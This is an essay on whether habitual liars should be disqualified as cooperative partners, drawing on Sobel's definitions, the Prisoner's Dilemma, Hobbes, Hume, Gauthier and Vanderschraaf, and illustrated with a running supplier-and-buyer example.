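# Should deception disqualify an agent from cooperation? Honesty in game theory and ethics

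## What does it mean to call a liar non-cooperative?

Game theorists and moral philosophers both study how to deal with agents whose statements are unreliable. One answer is to class habitual liars as non-cooperative and refuse them as partners. A supplier, for example, has promised a buyer five delivery dates, knowing each time that the goods would come later, and now offers her a new contract at a good price. He lied five times, which is a fact about what he said and believed at the time. Whether this makes him a bad partner is a separate question that depends on what one means by lying and cooperation.

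### Lying, deception and damage

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines lying, deception and damage separately for two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows the true state of the world and sends a message. The receiver hears it, forms a belief about the state and makes a decision. In the supplier's case, the state is whether the goods will be on time, the message is the date he names, and the decision is whether the buyer books a crew to unload them.

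Some messages have an accepted meaning, which Sobel treats as a set of possible states. A message is a lie if the sender believes that the true state is outside that set. The definition does not depend on how the buyer will react or what the supplier hopes to gain. A supplier who expects to deliver on Friday but is late because a bridge closes has made a mistake. A supplier who says "Friday" while expecting to be late has lied, even if the delivery happens to arrive that day. So five late deliveries alone do not prove five lies; the buyer also needs some evidence of what the supplier believed. (The same requirement makes it hard to tell when a false statement by an AI system is a lie.) Sobel accepts that ironic remarks typically count as lies on his definition. Ordinary usage is narrower. To match it, we can add a condition and define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false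 but presents as true.

Deception is causing or trying to cause a false belief, with or without a lie, and nobody can identify it from the words alone. It depends on how the audience will take them. In Sobel's version a message is deceptive if the sender had another message available that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Write μ(θ | m) for the probability that the receiver gives to state θ after hearing message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n, one that would leave the receiver thinking θ possible, such that

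μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all. The beliefs after m are the beliefs after n with some falsehood mixed in.

Suppose that half of the supplier's orders run late. When an order is on time, he says so. When it is late, he admits it half the time and says "on time" the other half. The buyer therefore hears "on time" about three of every four orders, and one of those three is late. If she knows his habits exactly, she will put the chance of lateness at one third when she hears "on time". If he had admitted the delay, she would have been certain of it. Saying "on time" about a late order therefore deceives her in Sobel's sense, with p equal to one third, even though she is not mistaken about what sort of supplier he is.

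Sobel contrasts his definition of deception with that of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who reserve the word for beliefs that are inconsistent with how the sender behaves. Such beliefs cannot occur in a standard equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The disagreement matters to a buyer who thinks that knowing she is dealing with a liar is enough protection. On Sobel's account, this knowledge keeps her from being wrong on average, but she can still be misled about a particular order. She avoids deception completely on this account only if she lets no message change her beliefs.

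A message damages its receiver if another message would have led her to a decision with a better payoff for her. For example, a seller's false delivery date damages a buyer if it leads her to pay a crew to wait for goods that do not arrive. If she would have booked the crew whatever the seller said, the false date still deceives her but does not damage her. Deception can even benefit the person deceived. Sobel gives the possible example of a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis.

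A person can lie without deceiving anyone, and can deceive someone without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each. In the first, from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student who cheated in an exam tells the dean that he did not. The lie deceives nobody, and the student doesn't intend the dean to believe it. He denies cheating because he knows the dean punishes only students who admit to it. In the second, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

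Philosophers disagree about whether the student really lies. On the traditional definition he does not, because he does not intend the hearer to believe his false statement. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan instead require the speaker to think that the hearer is justified in taking him to be sincere. Carson objected that, on their definition, a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who he knows distrust him. The supplier's sixth false date, offered to a buyer who openly disbelieves him, would then not be a lie, and if his reputation were bad enough, he could not lie at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that Carson's own definition, on which a liar must vouch for the truth of what he says, has the same consequence. Sobel's definition avoids the problem because it does not refer to the hearer.

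### One lie, a habit and an ability

A habitual liar is an agent whose lies form a predictable pattern. The supplier qualifies if the buyer can predict from his record that the sixth date will also be false. She needs to know how many orders he has taken, because five false dates in five orders make a pattern, while five in two hundred may reflect one bad month. She also needs to know what he lied about. If he misstates every date but never a price or the grade of his steel, she can predict little beyond his dates. The pattern can also end, for instance when he leaves an employer who expected him to lie.

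An agent that has lied once may have no pattern of lying, and an agent that is able to lie may never have done it. The ability to lie is a poor basis for choosing partners because any agent that can make statements at will has it. Sobel shows that a sender with a finite set of messages always has some way to communicate without deceiving, so being able to deceive does not mean that an agent will.

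### Cooperation as a move in a game

In game theory "cooperate" describes what a player does in a social dilemma: take the action that benefits the group at some cost to oneself. To defect is to take the action that benefits oneself at the group's expense. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in succession. The entry also points out that simple exchange has the same structure: each party would like to receive what the other holds and keep what it has. The buyer can pay in full or find a pretext to withhold payment, and the supplier can ship sound goods or shoddy ones. With the payoffs that the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses, and the buyer's payoff first in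 each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and so does he. If both follow their own interest, they therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. The argument holds for any payoffs in the same order, with the lone defector's highest, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and the lone cooperator's lowest.

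The players in the table don't communicate. Suppose they can first engage in cheap talk, which means sending messages that cost nothing and bind nobody. The supplier says, "I will ship sound goods." This changes no number in the table, and in a single play defection still pays him more. If he then ships shoddy goods, as he planned, he has both lied and defected. He might instead lie about the date but ship sound goods at the agreed price. The table has no entry for the date, so it doesn't settle whether that lie is itself a defection.

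Cheap talk can still carry information where the players' interests overlap, though the receiver may not be able to take the words literally. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the sender says the same thing whatever the truth is and the receiver ignores it. Sobel describes a model, from work with Navin Kartik, in which senders systematically exaggerate, receivers correct for it and no one is fooled. Even so, in a standard class of cheap-talk games, both players do worse on average because the receiver cannot simply take the sender's word. She would always prefer the whole truth, and he too, judging before he learns the state, would expect to do better if she knew it.

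"Non-cooperative" also has a technical meaning in game theory, where it describes the game rather than the players' character. At a 1994 Nobel seminar, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi credited Nash with distinguishing cooperative from non-cooperative games. Players in a cooperative game can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and so can fully commit themselves to a strategy, while players in a non-cooperative game cannot. Two honest people are therefore in a non-cooperative game if they have no court to enforce their bargain, and even two liars are in a cooperative game if a court will certainly enforce their contract. The Prisoner's Dilemma is non-cooperative in this sense even when both players cooperate.

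Nash also proposed studying bargaining by treating each step of the negotiation as a move in a larger non-cooperative game. A false delivery date is then one more move, and the analyst has to work out how it affects the other player before condemning it.

### Four readings of the claim

"A habitual liar is non-cooperative" can be a definition, in which lying counts as defecting. If so, the buyer can call the supplier non-cooperative before seeing how the new contract goes, because he defected each time he gave a false date. Anyone defending this definition has to show that every lie benefits the speaker at the group's expense, and one clear counterexample would refute it. Even if the defence succeeds, the definition doesn't help the buyer predict what will happen with the next shipment.

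Read as a prediction, the claim is that agents who lie will also cheat. To test this, the buyer would compare suppliers who misstate dates with suppliers who do not, and see which group more often ships defective goods or disappears with a deposit. The answer could easily differ from one kind of lie to another. Even if the link were strong on average, she would still not know how much five lies about dates add to what she already knows about this man from his prices, his other customers and the goods themselves.

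Others defend the claim as a policy that protects cooperation by shutting liars out. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a society could admit deceivers only by mistake. The case for a policy depends on its effects when many people follow it, and these can differ from the merits of a single case. Refusing this supplier might keep ten others honest, even if he would have fulfilled the contract. The policy could also do harm, even if he would have cheated, if buyers who follow it turn away honest suppliers because of false rumours.

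The remaining claim is a moral judgement that liars forfeit something others owed them. The supplier might forfeit the benefit of the doubt, a fair hearing for his offer, or honesty from the people he lies to. Counting his late deliveries can't settle whether he has lost any of these. Anyone who makes this judgement has to explain what he was entitled to in the first place, and why lying about dates would make him lose that entitlement rather than a smaller one.

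The readings are independent enough that a sensible person could accept one and reject another. The buyer may think the supplier wronged her five times, still expect him to deliver sound goods, and sign.

### What the buyer can do about it

The mildest response is discounting, which means giving an agent's statements less weight while still dealing with it. The buyer signs, but plans for the goods to come two weeks after the date the supplier names. This works best if his lies are consistent. If he always names a date ten days too early, she can work out the true date, but if he lies only now and then, by varying amounts, she is left with the kind of doubt that the one-third figure measured.

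A more severe response is to refuse the deals that depend on his word and accept the others. She will not pay a deposit for goods he promises to deliver in June, but she will buy goods already in his warehouse after inspecting them, and pay when they reach her.

To disqualify an agent is to refuse all dealings with it because of its record of lying. Game theorists can represent this refusal with an optional version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the game describes. Either player may decline to play, and both then receive a payoff somewhere between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Defecting is no longer always the best reply, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by staying out. Suppose a buyer gets 2 if she stays out, 3 if she and the supplier both cooperate, and 0 if she cooperates and he defects.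 If she means to cooperate, dealing is better for her than refusing only if she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is above two thirds.

His five lies may well lower her estimate, but inspection and payment on delivery may raise it again, perhaps to near certainty. A buyer who relies on the estimate would then deal with him, while a buyer who has disqualified him would refuse even goods she can examine on the dock and pay for in cash.

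## What is the argument for shutting out those who deceive?

A buyer who can inspect a deceiver's goods and pay in cash needs a reason beyond the next shipment to turn them away. Hobbes gave the best-known one in *Leviathan* (1651), in an argument meant to persuade the deceiver that deceiving his helpers is against his own interest. The argument works only if those helpers have good reason to shut him out.

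### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes argues against an imaginary character, the Foole, who holds that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make covenants, agreements in which at least one side performs later and the other must trust it until then. He doesn't mind if people call breaking them unjust, but he asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him more.

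Hobbes confines the question to cases where the other side has already done its part, or where some power can make it do so. If the buyer has paid in advance, the supplier has her money whatever he does next, so shipping the goods would only cost him money. Where neither side has done its part and nobody can enforce the bargain, Hobbes thinks any reasonable suspicion makes it void, so backing out wrongs nobody.

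Hobbes replies that an act is unreasonable if a person could foresee that it would tend to ruin him, even if an accident turned it to his profit. He then argues that where no common power keeps order, nobody can survive by his own strength or cunning alone. Everyone needs confederates, who defend one another because each expects the same defence in return. Someone who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can expect only the safety his own power gives him, and whoever breaks a covenant in effect makes this declaration. A society formed for peace and defence will therefore admit him only by mistake, and will keep him only while its members fail to see the danger. He can't foresee or rely on such mistakes, and he perishes if the others cast him out, so breaking the covenant was unreasonable even if he happened to get away with it.

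Hobbes's claim is about what a person can count on when deciding whether to keep a covenant. As Darwall points out in *History of Modern Ethics*, Hobbes does not claim that keeping one always turns out best.

The offence in this argument is breaking a covenant, which is different from lying. A supplier who sincerely promises delivery on Friday but then sells the goods to a higher bidder has broken his word without lying, while one who lies about why an earlier order was late may break no covenant. The argument applies to lies to the extent that they show a willingness to deceive the people one depends on, and some lies are much stronger evidence of this than others.

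Hobbes also sets limits that a policy of disqualification could overlook. He says that a righteous man does not lose that title through one or a few unjust actions caused by sudden passion or mistake. He also rejects the view that people need not keep faith with heretics or known covenant-breakers. If a man's fault is enough to release us from a covenant, he argues, it should have been enough to stop us from making it. So the buyer may refuse a sixth contract because of the five false dates, but if she signs it knowing about them, she can't cite them to withhold payment.

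### Hume's penalty and Locke's category

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that the threat of exclusion gives people a motive to keep their promises. His *Of the obligation of promises* describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together. But the farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once the other harvest is in, so he doesn't help his neighbour, and both lose their crops. They can avoid this if they expect to keep dealing with each other and have a form of words that puts something at stake. Someone who says "I promise" accepts the penalty of "never being trusted again" if he breaks his word. That penalty gives him a new motive to act, which a bare statement of intention would not.

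Hume's penalty is milder than Hobbes's. Hume observes that people need no promise to exchange particular goods that are present, but do need one for future services and for goods that are absent or not yet singled out, such as ten bushels of corn. Taken literally, his penalty therefore gives a reason to refuse only the deals that depend on a promise-breaker's word.

John Locke's exclusion was wider and did not depend on anyone's record. In *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), he refused toleration to atheists because he thought that promises, covenants and oaths could have no hold on them. He added that people who undermine all religion cannot claim toleration in its name. Even an atheist who had kept every promise of his life could not earn an exemption. Locke's rule also assumes that people keep their word only from fear of God, whereas on Hume's account an atheist has an ordinary motive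 to keep his, because he wants others to go on trusting him. A rule that excluded agents merely because they are able to lie would have the same defect as Locke's, since it too would ignore their conduct.

### Liars whom nobody finds out

Hobbes's and Hume's arguments both rely on other people learning what the deceiver did. Hume himself saw that deception might go undiscovered. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he describes a "sensible knave" who accepts that honesty is generally the best policy and follows it in public, but cheats where he can profit without doing much damage to society.

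Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy such a man. He says that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to some tempting opportunity and then lose their reputation completely. But he mostly answers that even a knave who is never caught loses his peace of mind and a character he can look back on with satisfaction. This gives an honest person a reason to stay honest, but it doesn't help a community keep the knave out, because the community cannot see what he has lost.

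Modern critics of Hobbes make the same objection. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's version, in which a violation is reasonable if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain large enough. Suppose a breach would bring the supplier 1,000 and discovery would cost him 20,000 in lost trade. He can expect to profit if the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. Robson therefore distinguishes the overt Fool, who announces that he will break covenants when it suits him, from the covert Fool, who keeps this to himself. Hobbes's argument is very strong against the overt Fool, but few cheats announce their intentions.

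One reply is that a covert Fool who keeps cheating will eventually slip. If each breach carries a 4 per cent chance of discovery, twenty breaches carry about a 56 per cent chance of at least one discovery. However, his gains add up too, and with the figures above he still comes out ahead on average. Robson adds that cheating does psychological harm. The early breaches bring guilt, and if the guilt fades, the Fool breaks more covenants and takes more risks. His view of how far he can trust anyone else may also become intolerably bleak. The prospect of these harms may deter many people, but it will not deter someone who already feels little guilt.

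Kavka, as Darwall explains, also suggested a way to strengthen Hobbes's position. When the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, a person may do better by adopting a rule of keeping covenants, except when his life is at risk, than by judging each case separately. And if other people can tell something about how he makes decisions, he may have to be a covenant-keeper to be reliably known as one.

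### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

David Gauthier developed this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Gauthier thought that Hobbes could not refute the Foole as long as he judged whether each act was rational by the benefit of that act alone. Hobbes needed to say that keeping a covenant can be rational even when it does not benefit the person who keeps it, provided that being disposed to keep covenants does.

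Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever best serves his interests in each situation. A constrained maximizer cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate, and does so even when she could gain by exploiting them. Gauthier insists that she reasons differently from a far-sighted straightforward maximizer, who gives up a small gain now to protect his reputation. She would keep her side of a bargain even if nobody could ever discover a breach.

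Suppose two people meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 1 and the victim gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u′, and if both defect, each gets u″, where 1 > u′ > u″ > 0. Defecting gets you more whatever the other person does, but Gauthier replies that what she does depends on what she thinks of you, so straightforward maximization need not be the better choice. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximizers would each get u′ when they met, and all other meetings would end in u″. A constrained maximizer would then never do worse than a straightforward one, and would do better whenever she met another constrained maximizer.

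Real people are only partly transparent. Others can judge their dispositions, but not with certainty. Gauthier handles this with three probabilities:

- r is the chance that a person met at random is a constrained maximizer.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one, who does recognise her and exploits her.

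In all other cases both defect and get u″. The expected payoffs from a meeting are then:

| | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | u″ + p(u′ − u″) | u″ − qu″ |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | u″ + q(1 − u″) | u″ |

Weighting the columns by r and 1 − r, a constrained maximizer expects

u″ + rp(u′ − u″) − (1 − r)qu″,

while a straightforward maximizer expects

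u″ + rq(1 − u″).

The constrained maximizer does better if

rp(u′ − u″) > rq(1 − u″) + (1 − r)qu″.

Dividing both sides by rq(u′ − u″) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u″)/(u′ − u″) + (1 − r)u″/[r(u′ − u″)].

The first term on the right compares an exploiter's gain over mutual defection with a cooperator's. The second accounts for the losses constrained maximizers suffer when they meet straightforward maximizers, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

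If u′ = 2/3, u″ = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so p/q must be greater than 3. If constrained maximizers recognise each other three times in four, exploiters must succeed against them less than one time in four. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, p/q must exceed 11, and at the same recognition rate exploiters must succeed less than about 7 per cent of the time. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, p/q must exceed 2. The disposition therefore benefits people most where it is already common, and may not benefit the first few who adopt it.

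This argument supports choosing partners by their disposition, which a record of lying only partly reveals. Constrained maximizers will refuse to cooperate with a man who says he will cheat whenever it benefits him, even though he is not lying. Someone who lies about his age but always keeps his bargains may be a constrained maximizer himself.

Lying matters more directly when exploiters use it to pass as cooperators. Successful mimicry raises q and may also lower p, because constrained maximizers become more suspicious of one another. If the mimicry is perfect, they are no more likely to cooperate with each other than to fall for an exploiter, so p/q cannot be greater than 1. But the condition always requires a ratio greater than 1, since 1 − u″ is larger than u′ − u″. Gauthier's answer therefore fails against perfect mimics, however many constrained maximizers there are. If the mimicry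 is imperfect, whether his answer works depends on how well people can tell cooperators from exploiters, an empirical question the derivation leaves open.

The step from disposition to act also poses a problem. Suppose the buyer pays in advance because she can see that the supplier is a constrained maximizer. Once he has her money, he would do better to change his disposition and keep the goods. If she foresees this, she won't pay, and cooperation fails. Zenzinger, who takes this objection from the philosopher Richmond Campbell, concludes that Gauthier must show that people cannot change their disposition after adopting it. Finding no explicit argument for this in Gauthier, he argues that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it is rational to do what is necessary to put it into effect, which here includes giving up the power to change it.

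This shows at most why someone would want to bind himself. It doesn't show that he can, or that keeping faith is rational if he finds he is still free. Darwall notes that Kavka's version of Hobbes leaves the same gap, because a person may be convinced both that he should be someone who inflexibly keeps covenants and that he would do best to break this one. The Foole can exploit the gap because he asked about the act. The buyer has less reason to worry about it, since she needs to know only whether the supplier will ship the goods. If he keeps his bargains out of habit or pride, it makes no difference to her whether doing so is rational.

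### What a community has to know

A community that wants to exclude cheats has to find out who they are. Vanderschraaf (2007) studied what this takes in *Covenants and reputations*, using a "Covenant Game", an optional Prisoner's Dilemma in which players meet different partners over time. Each player can perform, double-cross or boycott. Two performers get 1 each, a player who double-crosses a performer gets 1 + g, and a boycott by either player gives both 0.

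Players who follow the strategy Vanderschraaf calls Humean keep their agreements with innocent partners and boycott guilty ones. A player becomes guilty by breaking an agreement with an innocent partner or by dealing with a guilty one at all, even honestly. So in a community that follows this strategy, the buyer would lose her good name by buying from the supplier, however carefully she inspected his steel.

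Universal use of the Humean strategy is an equilibrium as long as players care enough about the future. How much they must care depends on the chance that the community discovers an offence. Write δ for the discount factor (the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's), x for the chance of having a partner in any round, and d for the chance of discovery. The condition is

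δ ≥ (1 + g − x)/(1 + g − x + dx).

With g = 1 and a partner in every round, this becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + d). The discount factor must be at least 1/2 if cheating is certain to be discovered, and at least about 0.91 if the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. If cheating is never discovered, no discount factor below 1 is enough. This answers Kavka's objection only for communities that detect cheating often enough.

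In this model, a cheat is discovered only when the cheating becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. Otherwise even the victim keeps honoring her covenants with the cheat, because if she boycotted him alone, the others might take her for the offender. Vanderschraaf concludes that reputation can enforce covenants if a community has a reliable judge and a reliable way to spread the verdicts. Such a community may not need Hobbes's sovereign to punish offenders.

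Communities without such institutions have to rely on gossip, which Vanderschraaf studied by simulation. Agents moved around a grid of 2,500 cells, 70 per cent of them occupied, and played when they came face to face. Half were Humeans, who boycotted anyone on their blacklist and exchanged lists with the partners they dealt with. The other half were Fooles. In an earlier version by Gaylord and D'Andria, the Fooles double-crossed everyone who had not already double-crossed them, the blacklists were always truthful, and the Humeans did far better. In Vanderschraaf's version, the Fooles double-crossed only a third of the time and added their victims' names to the lists they passed on. Over 500 rounds, these Fooles earned more on average than the Humeans, who had begun to boycott innocent agents.

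Vanderschraaf changed two things at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the Fooles' success came from the false reports. His further runs suggest that restraint also mattered. When the Fooles still slandered their victims but double-crossed three quarters of the time, they had lost their lead by about the 600th round. The make-up of the population mattered too. Humeans eventually overtook the slandering Fooles when Humeans were three quarters of the population, but lost steadily when they were a quarter. As Vanderschraaf says, these models are very simple. They show that gossip can fail to protect honest agents, but not how often it does.

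Another weakness of the Humean strategy is that guilt is permanent. If players sometimes make mistakes, everyone eventually becomes guilty and all cooperation ends. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009) considers a more forgiving strategy from the economist Robert Sugden, in which an offender regains his innocence by performing a set number of times. This strategy can also be an equilibrium, with the same expected payoff for everyone as the Humean strategy, and it allows cooperation to recover after a mistake. A community that disqualifies liars for life therefore gives up this protection against error and gains nothing in expected payoff. However, forgiveness requires members to know when an offender became guilty as well as who he is.

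Vanderschraaf also argues that Hobbes took for granted how everyone else would behave. If most people defect, the Foole loses little by defecting too, and if they cooperate with everybody regardless of past conduct, he can exploit them. The repeated game does not guarantee that a community will settle on rewarding good conduct and punishing bad.

In the hardest case for exclusion, a Foole has a magic ring that lets him make covenants under someone else's appearance and then vanish, so the community will punish the person he impersonated. If the ring might one day fail, members can deter him by never forgiving a known ring-user, provided discovery is likely enough and everyone cares enough about the future. If the ring never fails, they can punish him only indirectly. Each time he cheats someone, there is some chance that the victim will stop cooperating with anyone, and enough such victims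 would destroy the cooperation he depends on. Vanderschraaf calls both replies inconclusive because the Foole has no reason to assume that people will adopt such punitive strategies. The indirect one also deters him only by putting every honest member's cooperation at risk.

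## Is every liar a defector?

Hobbes, Gauthier and Vanderschraaf were mainly concerned with people who break agreements. Their arguments would cover every liar if lying were by definition a form of defection, but that definition fails if some liars cooperate.

### An announcement before the game

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma between the buyer and the supplier, and let him first announce what he will ship. The announcement is cheap talk, so the payoffs stay the same. Suppose that the buyer believes him and that, like Gauthier's constrained maximizer, she pays if she expects sound goods and withholds payment if she expects shoddy ones. (If she cared only about her own payoff, she would withhold payment whatever he announced.) The supplier can then be any of four agents:

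| Supplier | Announces | Ships | Buyer's response | Buyer gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest cooperator** | sound goods | sound goods | pays | 3 | 3 |
| **Honest defector** | shoddy goods | shoddy goods | withholds payment | 1 | 1 |
| **Lying defector** | sound goods | shoddy goods | pays | 0 | 5 |
| **Lying cooperator** | shoddy goods | sound goods | withholds payment | 5 | 0 |

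The two defectors ship the same goods, so any difference in the buyer's payoff comes from the lie. The honest defector's warning lets her protect herself and get 1. If she trusts the lying defector, she pays and gets 0. She would have got 3 from an honest cooperator, so she loses 2 because the supplier defects and another 1 because she believed him. A warning helps her even more if she can decline to deal. If declining gives her 2, she gets 2 when an honest defector warns her and still gets 0 when a lying defector fools her.

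The supplier's payoffs help explain why people equate lying with defecting. Suppose his partner trusts what he says. If he plans to defect, he gets 5 by lying about it and 1 by admitting it. If he plans to cooperate, he gets 3 by saying so and 0 by saying the opposite. He therefore has a reason to lie when he plans to defect and to be honest when he plans to cooperate.

The lying cooperator's lie raises the buyer's payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers his own from 3 to 0, so together they get 5 instead of the 6 that honesty would have given them. It is hard to see why anyone would tell this lie to a partner who returns good treatment. It makes more sense with a partner who would take advantage of an honest offer.

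### The contestant who said he would steal

In the final round of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two players each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They may talk before choosing, and usually each promises to split. *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"* (Brams and Mor, 2019) cites an analysis which found that at least one player stole in 69 per cent of 287 episodes.

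In one episode, a player named Nick told his opponent, Ibrahim, that he would steal no matter what, and promised to share the money after the show if Ibrahim split. According to *Heart of Gold*, a blog post about the episode, Ibrahim suggested they both split, Nick refused, and the unedited argument lasted about 45 minutes. Ibrahim finally chose to split, and so did Nick. Priceonomics' *How do you convince someone you're honest?* puts the jackpot at £13,600, so each won £6,800.

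If Nick was going to steal, Ibrahim would win nothing by stealing too, while splitting gave him some hope of half the money. An interviewer later asked Ibrahim whether he would have split if he had known that Nick would. Brams and Mor report that he answered, "No, never." A believable promise to split would therefore have led him to steal. The lie even damaged Ibrahim by Sobel's test, since the truth would have let him take the whole jackpot. Yet Nick took the cooperative action, at the risk of getting nothing, and lied to stop Ibrahim from defecting.

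Brams and Mor explain Nick's choice by supposing that he wanted the audience to see him act honourably. They infer this from what he did, and admit that such reasoning may look circular. The game is also not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players care only about money, because a player whose opponent steals gets nothing whichever ball he picks. The trick would probably work less well on anyone who had seen the episode. These caveats don't change the fact that Nick lied and still cooperated.

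### Cooperating with whom?

The prisoners who gave the dilemma its name are another counterexample. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up their story for a class of psychology students at Stanford, according to INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. In Anatol Rapoport's version, police find stolen goods in two men's apartments. They can convict both men of possession, which carries one year in prison. Burglary carries five, but the police can't prove it unless someone confesses. If both men confess, each serves three years. Whatever the other does, each man does better by confessing, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

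In the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners cooperate with each other by keeping the truth from the prosecutor, and defect by telling it. Staying silent is enough to cooperate, but if the prosecutor asks a guilty prisoner directly whether he did it and the prisoner says no, he is both lying and cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners' cooperation is bad for the people they robbed. Econlib gives a commercial example with the same structure. Coca-Cola and Pepsi each make $10 million a month if both charge a high price and $9 million if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it makes $12 million and its rival makes $7 million. Keeping the price high counts as cooperation between the firms, though their customers pay more. An executive who lies to those customers by saying that rising costs forced the price up is still cooperating with his rival.

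So whether an act is a defection depends on which group it is measured against. If the supplier is saving his steel for the buyer and tells her competitor that he has none left, he helps the buyer by lying to the competitor.

Counting everyone affected as the group does not rescue the definition. The burglars would then be defecting against society when they kept silent, but they would also be defecting if they robbed a house openly, without lying. Some lies also leave everyone affected better off.

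### White lies

Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, distinguished between lies that help both the speaker and the hearer and lies that help the hearer at the speaker's expense. Adding the lies that harm the hearer gives four types:

| | Hearer gains | Hearer loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker gains** | Pareto white lie | black lie |
| **Speaker loses** | altruistic white lie | spiteful lie |

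*Lying on networks* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2020) describes the game that Erat and Gneezy used to separate the four types of lie. A sender rolls a die in private and tells a receiver a number, and the receiver guesses what the die showed. If the guess is right, both get 0. If it is wrong, the receiver gets *r* and the sender gets *s*. A receiver who believes a false number guesses wrong, so the experimenter can make the same false report any of the four types by changing *r* and *s*.

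Suppose that *r* is 5 and *s* is −1. The sender can tell the truth, which leaves both payoffs at 0, or lie, which loses the sender 1 and gives the receiver 5. Telling the truth is the selfish choice here, and the altruistic white lie fits the definition of cooperation because it raises the pair's total payoff while lowering the sender's.

A Pareto white lie requires no sacrifice, so it is not cooperation in the strict sense, but it is not defection either. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) repeats an example from Erat and Gneezy, who ask whether a supervisor should tell a poor performer the truth if it would hurt his confidence and his later work. If she praises him and he improves, both may gain.

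Erat and Gneezy found that a large fraction of their participants were reluctant to tell lies of this kind, even when both sides would gain. The review *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* lists several other experiments that found such reluctance and several that did not. A person who refuses to lie may have good reasons, but in this game her honesty leaves both players with less money.

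The black lie comes closest to defection, because the speaker gains and the hearer loses. But if the liar gains 5 and the hearer loses 1, the pair is 4 better off. The hearer can still complain that the liar took something from her, but that complaint doesn't depend on how the pair did overall. A spiteful lie harms the pair more than most black lies do, but it isn't a defection either, because the speaker doesn't benefit.

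### Bluffs

A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand wants the others to think it is strong. If they fold, he wins exactly what they lose, because poker is a zero-sum game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can do better by cooperating and getting 3 each, but in a two-player zero-sum game no outcome is better for both players than another. Neither player can act to benefit the pair, so a bluff is neither cooperation nor defection.

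The die game becomes zero-sum if the sender gains 1 and the receiver loses 1 whenever she guesses wrong. In the equilibrium that Capraro and colleagues derive, the sender names the true number one time in six and the receiver believes him one time in six. If he told the truth more often, she would do better by always believing him. If he told it less often, she would do better by always picking one of the other five numbers. She therefore learns nothing about the die from what he says. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains that whenever the players' interests are opposed, cheap talk carries no information in any equilibrium and the receiver ignores it.

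Crawford notes that people nevertheless fall for such messages. Before the D-Day landings of 1944, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans defended Calais too heavily, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford admits that the real history was more complex, but compares it with an episode in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a general named Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy, Cao Cao, takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught. Kongming deceived his enemy with a true signal rather than a false one. Neither he nor the Allies owed their enemies cooperation over where the battle would take place.

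A bluff also differs from an ordinary lie because a bet on a weak hand asserts nothing, and the other players know that people bet on weak hands. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) distinguishes bluffing from deception because a bluffer exploits beliefs that are imprecise but not incorrect.

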